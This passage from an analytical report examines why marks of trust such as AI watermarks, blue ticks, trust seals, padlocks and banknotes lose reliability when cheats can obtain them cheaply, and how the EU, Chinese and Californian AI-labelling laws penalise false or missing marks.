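Wrong results have changed how fact-checkers use particular tools. Until Google fixed Gemini, Lead Stories advised people to start a new chat for every file. Full Fact kept using detectors after its October investigation. Five weeks later, its *AI picture of Saudi tower attack circulates online* (2026) relied on OpenAI's detector for a picture of a damaged skyscraper, and also compared the picture with official images of the attacks. The babblers behaved similarly, discounting a repeated call but still responding to a different one. Full Fact's approach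 also resembles the checking that lowered the share of false marks in the model, except that a fact-checker's work can protect many viewers at once.

Platforms have often failed to respond even to true marks. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, attaches signed credentials to every video, but a reporter for The Verge found no AI labels on any of the Sora videos they had seen reposted on X, Instagram and TikTok. One video appeared to be security footage of a man catching a baby falling from a window. It had almost two million views on TikTok, and thousands of commenters argued over whether it was real. Reposting may have removed the credentials, but the video also appeared to carry a blurred Sora logo, which a moderator could have noticed. The missing label may have made a false claim easier to believe, as the survey suggests can happen.

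Many platforms instead ask users to disclose AI content. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' discussions considered this the least reliable method because it depends on honesty. Half of them also worried that a platform could use labels to push its own agenda. This gives platforms a particular reason to be careful with false AI marks, since a wrong label on a politician's real photograph could look like political bias even if a faulty detector caused it.

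People's reactions to false labels so far match the animal evidence only loosely. People kept using labels when a third of them were wrong, much as babblers kept fleeing when most alarms were false. But a babbler soon finds that there is no hawk, while someone scrolling past a labelled photograph may never learn that the label was wrong.

An experiment could test whether people adjust their trust as the model predicts by telling them after each post whether its label was correct and varying the share of wrong labels between groups. If the model is right, people should still use labels when few are wrong and increasingly ignore them once the share of wrong labels passes the trust threshold. Reducing participants' pay more for some kinds of mistakes than others would show whether the threshold depends on the stakes.

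## Earlier marks of trust that became cheap

Several older marks of trust are rough precedents for forged watermarks and labels on AI-generated content. Each became easy for cheats to get while people still relied on it, and researchers recorded at least part of what happened next.

### Job application letters

Tailoring a cover letter to a freelance job used to take time that a careless applicant might not spend. Employers could therefore treat a well-tailored letter as a sign of a good worker, even if it contained no proof of skill. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, anyone could produce such a letter in seconds.

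*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies the effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a short letter and a price. The study covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which drew 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

To measure how well a letter fitted its job, they had a language model answer nine questions about it, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job post. They gave double weight to the five questions about tailoring and scored those as zero if the freelancer had sent almost the same letter elsewhere. The total could range from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

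Galdin and Silbert then estimated the price cut that would help an applicant as much as a letter one standard deviation better. They made the same estimate for the reputation score the platform calculates from a freelancer's record.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut worth as much as a better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

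Before ChatGPT, a good cover letter took little work, and applicants spent an average of about a minute and a half between opening the job post and applying. But the same freelancer wrote better-tailored letters when they took longer, and freelancers who had taken longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the 2024 data, better letters no longer predicted a five-star rating. Letters from an AI tool that the platform launched in April 2023 averaged 11.9 points, and those that took longer scored lower.

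Employers adjusted within months. Three extra points had raised an applicant's chance of getting the job by 30 to 40 per cent. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT came out and fell to about 10 per cent once the platform had its own tool. These employers were paying for work and soon found out whether it was good, unlike people scrolling past labelled pictures.

Employers still gave cover letters some weight, which resembles the partial trust in the model of forgers and viewers. They may also have done so because they were still adjusting in 2024, or because they liked a clear letter for its own sake. They also gave more weight to reputation, somewhat as Siberian jays rely on callers they know. This probably makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

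To estimate who lost, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market using data from before ChatGPT, then simulated it without letters. In the simulation, freelancers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able freelancers tended to need higher pay, so they did badly when employers had little besides price to judge them by. Wages fell by 5 per cent. Employers gained very slightly, because the lower wages more than made up for the weaker workers. The harm therefore fell mainly on good senders, as in the model of forgers and viewers. But the simulation goes further than what had happened by 2024, when letters still had some influence on hiring.

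In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) also found that letters on Freelancer.com had become less informative, but they found no evidence that overall wages or how often employers and freelancers matched had changed. The two papers can both be right about hiring, since the number of hires can hold steady while different people get the jobs. They seem to disagree more about what else employers can use to judge freelancers. Cui, Dias and Ye warn that the damage could be worse in markets with fewer credible alternatives to the letter, whereas Galdin and Silbert estimate that freelancers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability.

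### Twitter's blue tick

Twitter introduced its blue tick in 2009 to help people tell real accounts from impostors. The tick was free, but the account had to belong to a notable person or organisation, and the owner had to prove who they were, for example with a driving licence. On 9 November 2022, two weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began selling the tick to anyone for $8 a month and stopped checking identity. This made the tick more expensive for new honest users and easier for impostors to get, which is the reverse of what the honesty condition requires.

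Musk argued that a fee would keep out automated accounts, but impostors appeared almost immediately. One bought a verification tick for a fake account of the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Account Verification on Social Media* that Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account, and that Eli Lilly's market value had dropped by billions of dollars by then. They caution that it is hard to tell whether the tweet caused the drop.

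Twitter paused sales of the tick after two days and resumed them in December, this time requiring a confirmed phone number and a minimum account age. Until April 2023, people who had earned the tick under the old rules kept it, and in a post it looked the same as a paid one. Xiao and colleagues compared 2.85 million accounts before and after the change. Accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies were disproportionately likely to gain a tick, which suggests some buyers were exploiting its old meaning. Accounts that posted conservative political content or praised Musk were also disproportionately likely to gain one, but their owners may simply have wanted to support him.

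In January 2023, after Twitter had stopped requiring proof of identity for a blue tick, Xiao and colleagues surveyed 299 American adults, and more than half thought that proof was still required. Later in 2023, Powers, Gravel and colleagues surveyed 1,600 Americans for *I can say I'm John Travolta…but I'm not John Travolta* (2024). Most knew that anyone could buy the tick, but many still believed that Twitter checked who the buyer was.

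It is harder to say whether people came to trust ticked accounts less, because the tick had never made posts much more credible. *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues, 2019) found that the tick made no significant difference to whether people would share or act on a tweet from an unfamiliar account. George Mason University's *Verification on Twitter does not signal credibility for consumers, says Mason researcher* (2019) reports a similar result from another study. Before the sale, people could use the tick to tell the real account from others with the same name, and these studies do not show how far people can still use it that way.

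Powers and colleagues also ran an experiment on how the policy for awarding ticks affects a post's credibility. They showed people two contradictory posts, then described a policy and asked them to judge the posts again. People found the ticked account's post more credible if the policy required government ID and only notable accounts could apply. Whether the account had paid made no difference to credibility, although people strongly disliked the idea of paying.

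People still buy the tick partly because the platform, now called X, has given paying accounts' posts more prominence since January 2023. A scammer can therefore profit from the tick even if nobody trusts it. The European Commission ruled the tick misleading when it fined X €120 million in December 2025 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). In March 2026 X proposed changes to the tick, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). In July 2026 BEUC, the European consumer organisation, put the cheapest subscription at $3 a month and complained that X had changed the tick's meaning but not its appearance.

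### Online trust seals

The blue tick became cheap when its owner changed the rules. A mark can also attract untrustworthy users from the start if its issuer charges everyone the same and checks too little. From the late 1990s, websites could pay an organisation called TRUSTe to certify how they handled personal information, and then display its seal. According to Datamation, the seal cost up to $7,000 a year, and critics said a company could get it with any privacy policy, even a poor one.

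In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman tested whether websites with TRUSTe's seal deserved more trust than those without it. He looked up safety ratings from the service SiteAdvisor for more than 500,000 popular websites. His summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, reports that 5.4 per cent of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

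TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to get certified and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. That is a reasonable defence of the privacy checks, but it doesn't rebut Edelman's comparison, because a site can follow its privacy policy and still be unsafe in other ways. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

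His figures show that the trust threshold is an incomplete test of a mark. Nearly 95 per cent of the sealed sites were fine, so most visitors could still have reasonably used them. But a visitor who trusted a site more because of its seal was making a mistake, since sites without the seal were safer on average. A test should therefore also compare the share of marked items that are false with the share of unmarked items that are bad.

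Dishonest sites probably had more to gain from the seal than honest ones. A famous shop already has its customers' trust, but an unknown site with something to hide may need a badge to get any, so it has more reason to pay the same fee. Stricter checks could change this by making the seal harder for bad sites in particular to get. Edelman contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements that did not show the same problem. His data cover websites, not their visitors, so they don't show whether anyone noticed.

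### The browser padlock

Cheats could get a real padlock instead of forging one. Browsers showed the padlock beside a web address to indicate that the connection was encrypted, so that nobody in between could read or alter the data. To offer such a connection, a website needs a certificate like the ones behind C2PA's credentials. Website owners usually had to pay for one until 2015, when Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began issuing them free and automatically.

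Encryption then became normal. In 2013, 14 per cent of the million most popular sites supported it, according to TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning*. By 2023 it covered more than 95 per cent of pages opened in Chrome on Windows. The first figure is a share of sites and the second a share of pages opened, but the rise is too large for that difference to matter.

Criminals also got certificates. Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* quotes Chrome's security team as saying that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate banks and other businesses to steal passwords, used encryption by 2023. The padlock accurately showed that the victim's connection was private, even though a thief ran the site.

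The padlock still correctly indicated an encrypted connection, but many people also took it to mean that the site was safe, and that conclusion was no longer reliable. If honest and dishonest sites are almost equally likely to have a padlock, seeing one gives a visitor almost no information about which kind of site it is. In Google's 2021 research, only 11 per cent of participants understood precisely what the padlock meant, even though the company had redesigned it five years earlier to reduce the confusion.

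Google eventually gave up on explaining the padlock. From September 2023, it replaced the padlock in desktop Chrome with a symbol of two sliders, which people associate with settings. Helme recounts in *It's been a really long time coming* that Google chose the sliders partly because the symbol "does not imply 'trustworthy'". In Chrome on iPhones, Google removed the padlock without replacing it.

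Chrome still warns people about pages without encryption. When almost every honest site has a mark, a missing mark becomes the useful signal. Provenance marks are far from common enough for that to work.

### Banknotes

Counterfeit euro banknotes are rare, even though anyone with a colour printer can make something that resembles a €50 note. The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports that 444,000 counterfeits were withdrawn during the year, or 14 for every million genuine notes in circulation. The rate has changed little since 2021, when it was 12 per million. It was 13 in 2022 and 16 in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes detected remains very low*.

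Suppose a shop makes €5 on a €50 sale, but loses the €45 that the goods cost if the note is counterfeit. By the threshold formula, the shop should accept €50 notes until one in ten is counterfeit. The official count of fourteen in a million is about 7,000 times lower. The comparison is rough, because the official count leaves out undetected counterfeits and because a counterfeit note may change hands more or less often than a real one. Even a large error would leave the counterfeit rate far below the threshold.

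The cost of printing a false note doesn't explain this. The European Central Bank says most counterfeits are easy to detect because they have no security features or very poor imitations of them. Convincing counterfeits are much harder to make, and crude ones don't circulate for long. Anyone can check a note in a few seconds by feeling it, looking at it and tilting it, without an account or a special device. Machines tested by central banks catch more counterfeits when businesses and banks process their cash.

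People who are handed banknotes also have a good reason to check them. Central banks do not refund counterfeits, so a shop loses money when its cashier misses one. A viewer who believes a false mark on a picture may lose nothing, and the harm may fall instead on the person in the picture.

Counterfeiters gain little from each success. A fake €50 note fools one person at a time and brings in at most €50, and someone has to risk getting caught spending it. The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* reports roughly 30,000 counterfeits in Germany in the first half of 2026, with an average value of about €58. Counterfeit €100 notes became more common while counterfeits of all other denominations declined, perhaps because forgers wanted more money for the risk. By contrast, one forged mark on a picture of a minister can mislead millions of people, and each extra copy costs the forger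 nothing.

Honest users pay nothing extra to use a genuine note, because the central banks bear the cost of the security features. Counterfeiting is also a serious crime, and the figures do not show how much of the low rate is due to policing and how much to the design of the notes.

### Comparing the five marks

The marks differed in whether cheats could get them on the same terms as honest users, and in how soon receivers learned of their mistakes.

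| Mark | Same terms for cheats? | When receivers learn of a mistake | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application letter | Yes, after ChatGPT | Usually within days, when the work arrives | Employers relied on it less |
| Blue tick | Yes, after November 2022 | Often never | Many people still misread it |
| TRUSTe seal | Largely | Often never | Sites with it were less safe than others |
| Padlock | Yes, especially once certificates were free | After a theft, if at all | Google replaced it |
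| Banknote | No | At the till or the bank | People still trust it |

The results fit the honesty condition better than the handicap principle. A TRUSTe seal could cost thousands of dollars a year, yet it was a worse sign than no seal, while a letter that took two minutes to write gave employers useful information. A mark was informative when good senders could produce it more easily than bad ones, or had more to gain from it. The letter lost much of its value when that difference disappeared, even though it had always been easy to write.

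The model's prediction about receivers was less accurate. Only employers reduced their trust roughly as the model's viewers do. People kept misreading the padlock and the tick, and a browser company and a regulator had to intervene. None of the four marks reached complete signal collapse, either. Freelancers can keep sending letters even though employers half ignore them, because the letters now take no effort to write, and X's customers are also paying for extra prominence. For provenance marks, the more likely danger may be that people keep trusting a mark that is no longer reliable.

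Five cases can't establish any of this firmly. They are well known because something dramatic happened to them or, with banknotes, because forgery is an obvious threat. A cheap mark that stayed reliable would attract little research. The banknote is also the only one of the five that is still trusted, and it differs from the others in many ways. It is a physical object, states protect it, machines check it, and the person who accepts a fake loses money. Any one of these differences might be irrelevant or essential to that trust.

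Comparisons within a single case are more convincing because fewer other things vary. The two seals Edelman studied competed in the same market, and the one with stricter checks did better. In the experiment by Powers and colleagues, identity checks on notable accounts made a tick more believable and payment did not. Both results suggest that checks that are harder for cheats than for honest people to pass work better than a fee that everyone pays. However, Edelman compared only two seals, and the participants in the experiment judged invented posts with no money at stake.

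## Legal penalties for false marks

A fine can make forgery unprofitable even when forging a mark costs almost nothing, and honest users pay nothing unless an authority fines them by mistake. The European Union, China and California all have new laws on AI marks, but only China's plainly forbids forging them. The other two mostly penalize companies that leave marks off.

### How likely a fine has to be

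In the model of forgers and viewers, the forgery cost already included any likely fine. To separate the two, let *c* now be only the forger's money and work, *p* the chance that an authority catches and punishes the forger for one false mark, and *F* the fine. (Earlier formulas used *p* and *F* for other things.) The forger then expects to pay

*c* + *pF*.

If a believable fake is worth *V*, forging stops paying when

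*p* > (*V* − *c*) / *F*.

Suppose a false mark costs €1 to forge and brings in €100, and the fine is €10,000. The forger loses money on average only if *p*, the probability of being fined, is above 99/10,000, or about 1 per cent.

A weaker threat still helps. If *p* is 0.5 per cent, the forger expects to pay €51. In the partly honest equilibrium, viewers would believe about 51 per cent of marks, compared with 1 per cent without a fine.

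Valuable forgeries are much harder to deter. If discrediting the photograph of the minister is worth €100,000, a fine of €10,000 is too small even if punishment is certain. With a 1 per cent chance of punishment, the fine would have to be almost €10 million, which few people could pay.

Even 1 per cent may be hard to reach. Somebody has to recognise the mark as forged, identify the forger, have legal power over them and prove the offence. If the chances of these four steps are 20, 20, 50 and 50 per cent, *p* is 1 per cent. If any one of those chances were halved, *p* would fall to 0.5 per cent and forgery would be profitable again.

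### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who has to mark what under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, must mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it. Deployers, who use AI professionally, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

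The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, came into force on 27 July, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. It gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Newer systems had to comply from the day they launched.

Neither duty covers someone who puts an AI mark on a genuine photograph. The rules for deployers also wouldn't apply to the minister's friends if they acted privately, because the Act exempts purely personal use. The Commission's examples of such use include making deepfakes and posting them on social media. A professional who gave a deepfake a forged news credential could be fined for hiding that AI made it, but not for the forgery itself.

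The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small companies, the maximum is whichever amount is lower. National authorities handle most of the enforcement, while the Commission's AI Office supervises systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Anyone can complain to the authorities.

A provider might also be liable for marks that other people can easily forge. Article 50 requires marking methods to be robust, which the European Commission interprets in its guidelines as distinguishing AI output from other content even under "adversarial attacks". A detector that flags a real photograph because someone copied a watermark onto it arguably does not meet this requirement. But providers need only do what is technically feasible with established methods, so Google would not have to adopt an experimental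 defence such as Tripwire-WM. The Commission's guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

Under the guidelines, completing the edges of a picture is a minor edit that needs no mark. If providers left such edits unmarked, the tablecloth trick would stop working with their tools. Providers may still mark these edits, as Apple does.

### The EU code of practice

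Companies can show they comply with Article 50 by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission has confirmed the code as adequate for this purpose. Companies that sign it must normally put both a signed record and a watermark on pictures, video and audio.

Their terms of use must forbid people from deliberately removing or tampering with marks in a file's metadata, except for legitimate reasons such as research and security audits. Copying a watermark onto a real photograph might not break this rule, because a watermark isn't metadata. The code also states that downstream enforcement "cannot be guaranteed". For open-source systems, a warning in the documentation is enough. The law firm Slaughter and May writes in *Transparency of AI-generated content* that the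 code offers "limited comfort" about what happens once content spreads across platforms.

Other parts of the code affect forgers more. Companies must protect their signing keys, except where a system runs somewhere that makes this impossible, such as the user's own computer. When they replace a detector, the new one must still recognise older marks. This requirement protects genuine marks, but it also prevents a company from simply rejecting a watermark that forgers have learned to copy.

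Users must also be able to download a detector's result as a signed file that includes the picture's hash and the time. The Intercept's reporters, who got contradictory answers about the White House picture, could have used such files to show what the detector found in that exact picture each time.

### China's ban on forging labels

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to put visible labels on much of their output and a hidden record in each file's metadata. Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, fabricate or conceal these labels, or to provide tools for doing so. Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content* translates the word for "fabricate" as "forge". Article 10 also forbids harming other people's lawful rights through improper labelling.

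Copying an AI watermark onto the photograph of the minister would therefore probably be illegal in China. The ban applies to labels for synthetic content, so it may not cover forged camera credentials. But users must declare any AI content they publish, and passing off an AI-generated image as a news photograph would break that rule.

Platforms have to check metadata and add a notice for viewers. If the metadata shows that AI made a picture, the notice must clearly say so. If only the user says so, the notice must say that AI might have made it, and if the platform finds other traces of AI, that the platform suspects AI made it. The different wordings show viewers how strong the evidence is. But the minister's friends could easily exploit the rule by posting the real photograph, declaring that AI made it, and leaving the platform to add the notice.

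The measures set no fines. Article 13 leaves punishment to the internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities under other laws, so a forger cannot tell from the measures how large *F* is.

The labels may increase *p*, though. Each hidden record must name the service that made the content and include a reference number. If a user asks for output without a visible label, the service must keep logs for at least six months. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that Yu Yonghe, an official at China's internet regulator, presented labels in February 2026 as a way to trace who generated content. But tracing a copied mark would lead investigators to whoever generated the original picture, who may be innocent.

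### California's AI Transparency Act

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) was due to start on 1 January 2026, but *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed it until 2 August. It originally covered only companies whose AI generators had more than a million monthly users. A further amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September, with immediate effect.

According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), companies must put a hidden mark in AI-generated pictures, video and audio. The mark must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as is technically feasible. The original Act mentioned only removal. The new wording may not cover copying, since a forger can copy a mark onto another picture without changing the first one.

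SB 1000 also requires the mark to record whether AI created the content or altered it, which could expose the tablecloth trick if detectors show the difference clearly. California exempts minor changes such as cropping and colour correction, but its list does not include extending a picture's edges, so a picture with the added strip of tablecloth may need a mark in California but not in the EU.

A company that breaks the law owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new one. Only public lawyers such as the state's Attorney General can sue, and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that private individuals cannot. SB 1000 sets a higher penalty of $50,000 a day for a company that wrongly presents its generator as a tool for disabled people, a category that is exempt until 2029.

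GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) sets out new duties for large platforms from 1 January 2027. They must show users what a picture's marks indicate about its origin, and must not knowingly strip credentials. If they let people download the credentials, the format must make them hard to attach to unrelated content. The last requirement is the closest to a rule against forgery, but it applies to platforms, not forgers.

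From 2028, Assembly Bill No. 853 requires makers of new cameras and phones to include, by default, a source mark that gives the maker, the model and the time. It does not require the camera to check where the picture came from, a check that Nikon's Z6III failed to make.

### What each law would do about a forgery

The table applies the three laws to some specific cases. Other laws, such as those on fraud or defamation, may also apply.

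| Case | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private person puts an AI mark on a real photograph | Not covered | Forbidden if malicious | Not covered |
| A private person puts a source mark on a fake | Not covered | Must declare that AI made it | Not covered |
| An AI company leaves its output unmarked | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Penalty under other laws | $5,000 a day |
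| A platform knowingly strips a credential from an AI picture | Discouraged | Forbidden if malicious | Forbidden from 2027 |

It is too early to judge how well these laws deter anyone. In early December 2026, the EU's marking duty had applied to older AI systems for only a few days. California's Act had been in effect for four months, and SB 1000 had already ended any lawsuits over conduct that it made legal.

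China's rules have been in force the longest. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) reported that large companies, including DeepSeek and the video platform Douyin, had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools by the time the rules took effect. This is evidence that well-known companies respond to such rules, but it is little evidence of how individual forgers will respond, since they have no public reputation to protect and the authorities would have to find them one at a time.

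### Catching forgers without punishing honest users

The best argument for penalties is that, unlike fees, they can meet the honesty condition without making honest marks more expensive, as long as the authorities punish the right people.

Prosecutors would often struggle to find the forgers. A wasp can attack a bluffer on the spot, but a prosecutor has to work out who is behind an anonymous account, and that person may live in a country that won't cooperate. A government that forges a mark has little to fear from its own courts. One advantage of withdrawing a stolen certificate is that nobody needs to identify the thief.

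Proving intent is difficult too. If the minister's friends used the tablecloth trick, they could say they only wanted a wider picture. The mark is accurate because AI did edit the photograph, so China's ban on fabricating labels may not apply. A prosecutor might have a stronger case under the rule against harming others through improper labelling, but would still have to show who was harmed and how.

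Punishing every false or misleading mark, whatever the intent, would make convictions easier but would also catch honest people, such as an assistant who didn't know that an AI editing tool adds a watermark. Adam Horshack, who made his Nikon Z6III sign a fake to expose a fault, could also face a fine. The EU code's exception for research would protect people like him, and a law against forgery could include a similar one.

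Even a low rate of wrongful fines can punish more honest users than forgers, because honest marks far outnumber forged ones. Suppose there are 1,000 forged marks and a million honest ones. If authorities punish 1 per cent of the forgeries and wrongly punish one in 10,000 of the honest marks, they will fine 10 forgers and 100 honest users. The news agency that pays €1 for a signature worth €50 would stop signing if its chance of a wrongful €10,000 fine rose above 0.49 per cent per picture. Requiring proof of malice reduces this risk but also lets more forgers go free.

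### Penalties for companies and platforms

AI companies and platforms have known addresses and enough money to pay a fine. They can also protect keys, disable a forger's tool or correct a label, which no court can make an anonymous forger do. The European Commission's €120 million fine on X, partly for its misleading blue tick, shows that a regulator can punish the issuer of a mark. Three months later, X proposed changes to the tick.

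The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. In California, a single failure that lasted all year would cost about $1.8 million if the courts counted one violation a day. A large company might find it cheaper to pay the California penalty than to redesign its watermark.

Fines for missing marks can also encourage false or misleading ones. A company in California risks a penalty if it leaves out a required mark, but the Act sets no penalty for marking a photograph that had only minor edits, so a company that is unsure has a reason to add the mark. The EU's rules are better balanced on this point, because the Commission expects marking methods to distinguish AI output from other content, so false alarms count against a provider too.

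Platforms that have to display marks may display forged ones. A hidden watermark that few people would have checked then becomes a notice under the picture, which makes the forgery more valuable. If the forger's gain rose from €100 to €1,000, the chance of punishment needed for a €10,000 fine to deter forgery would rise from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. Lawmakers could reduce the gain, even if nobody ever found the forger, by requiring platforms to correct a false label quickly once the photographer produces the original file.
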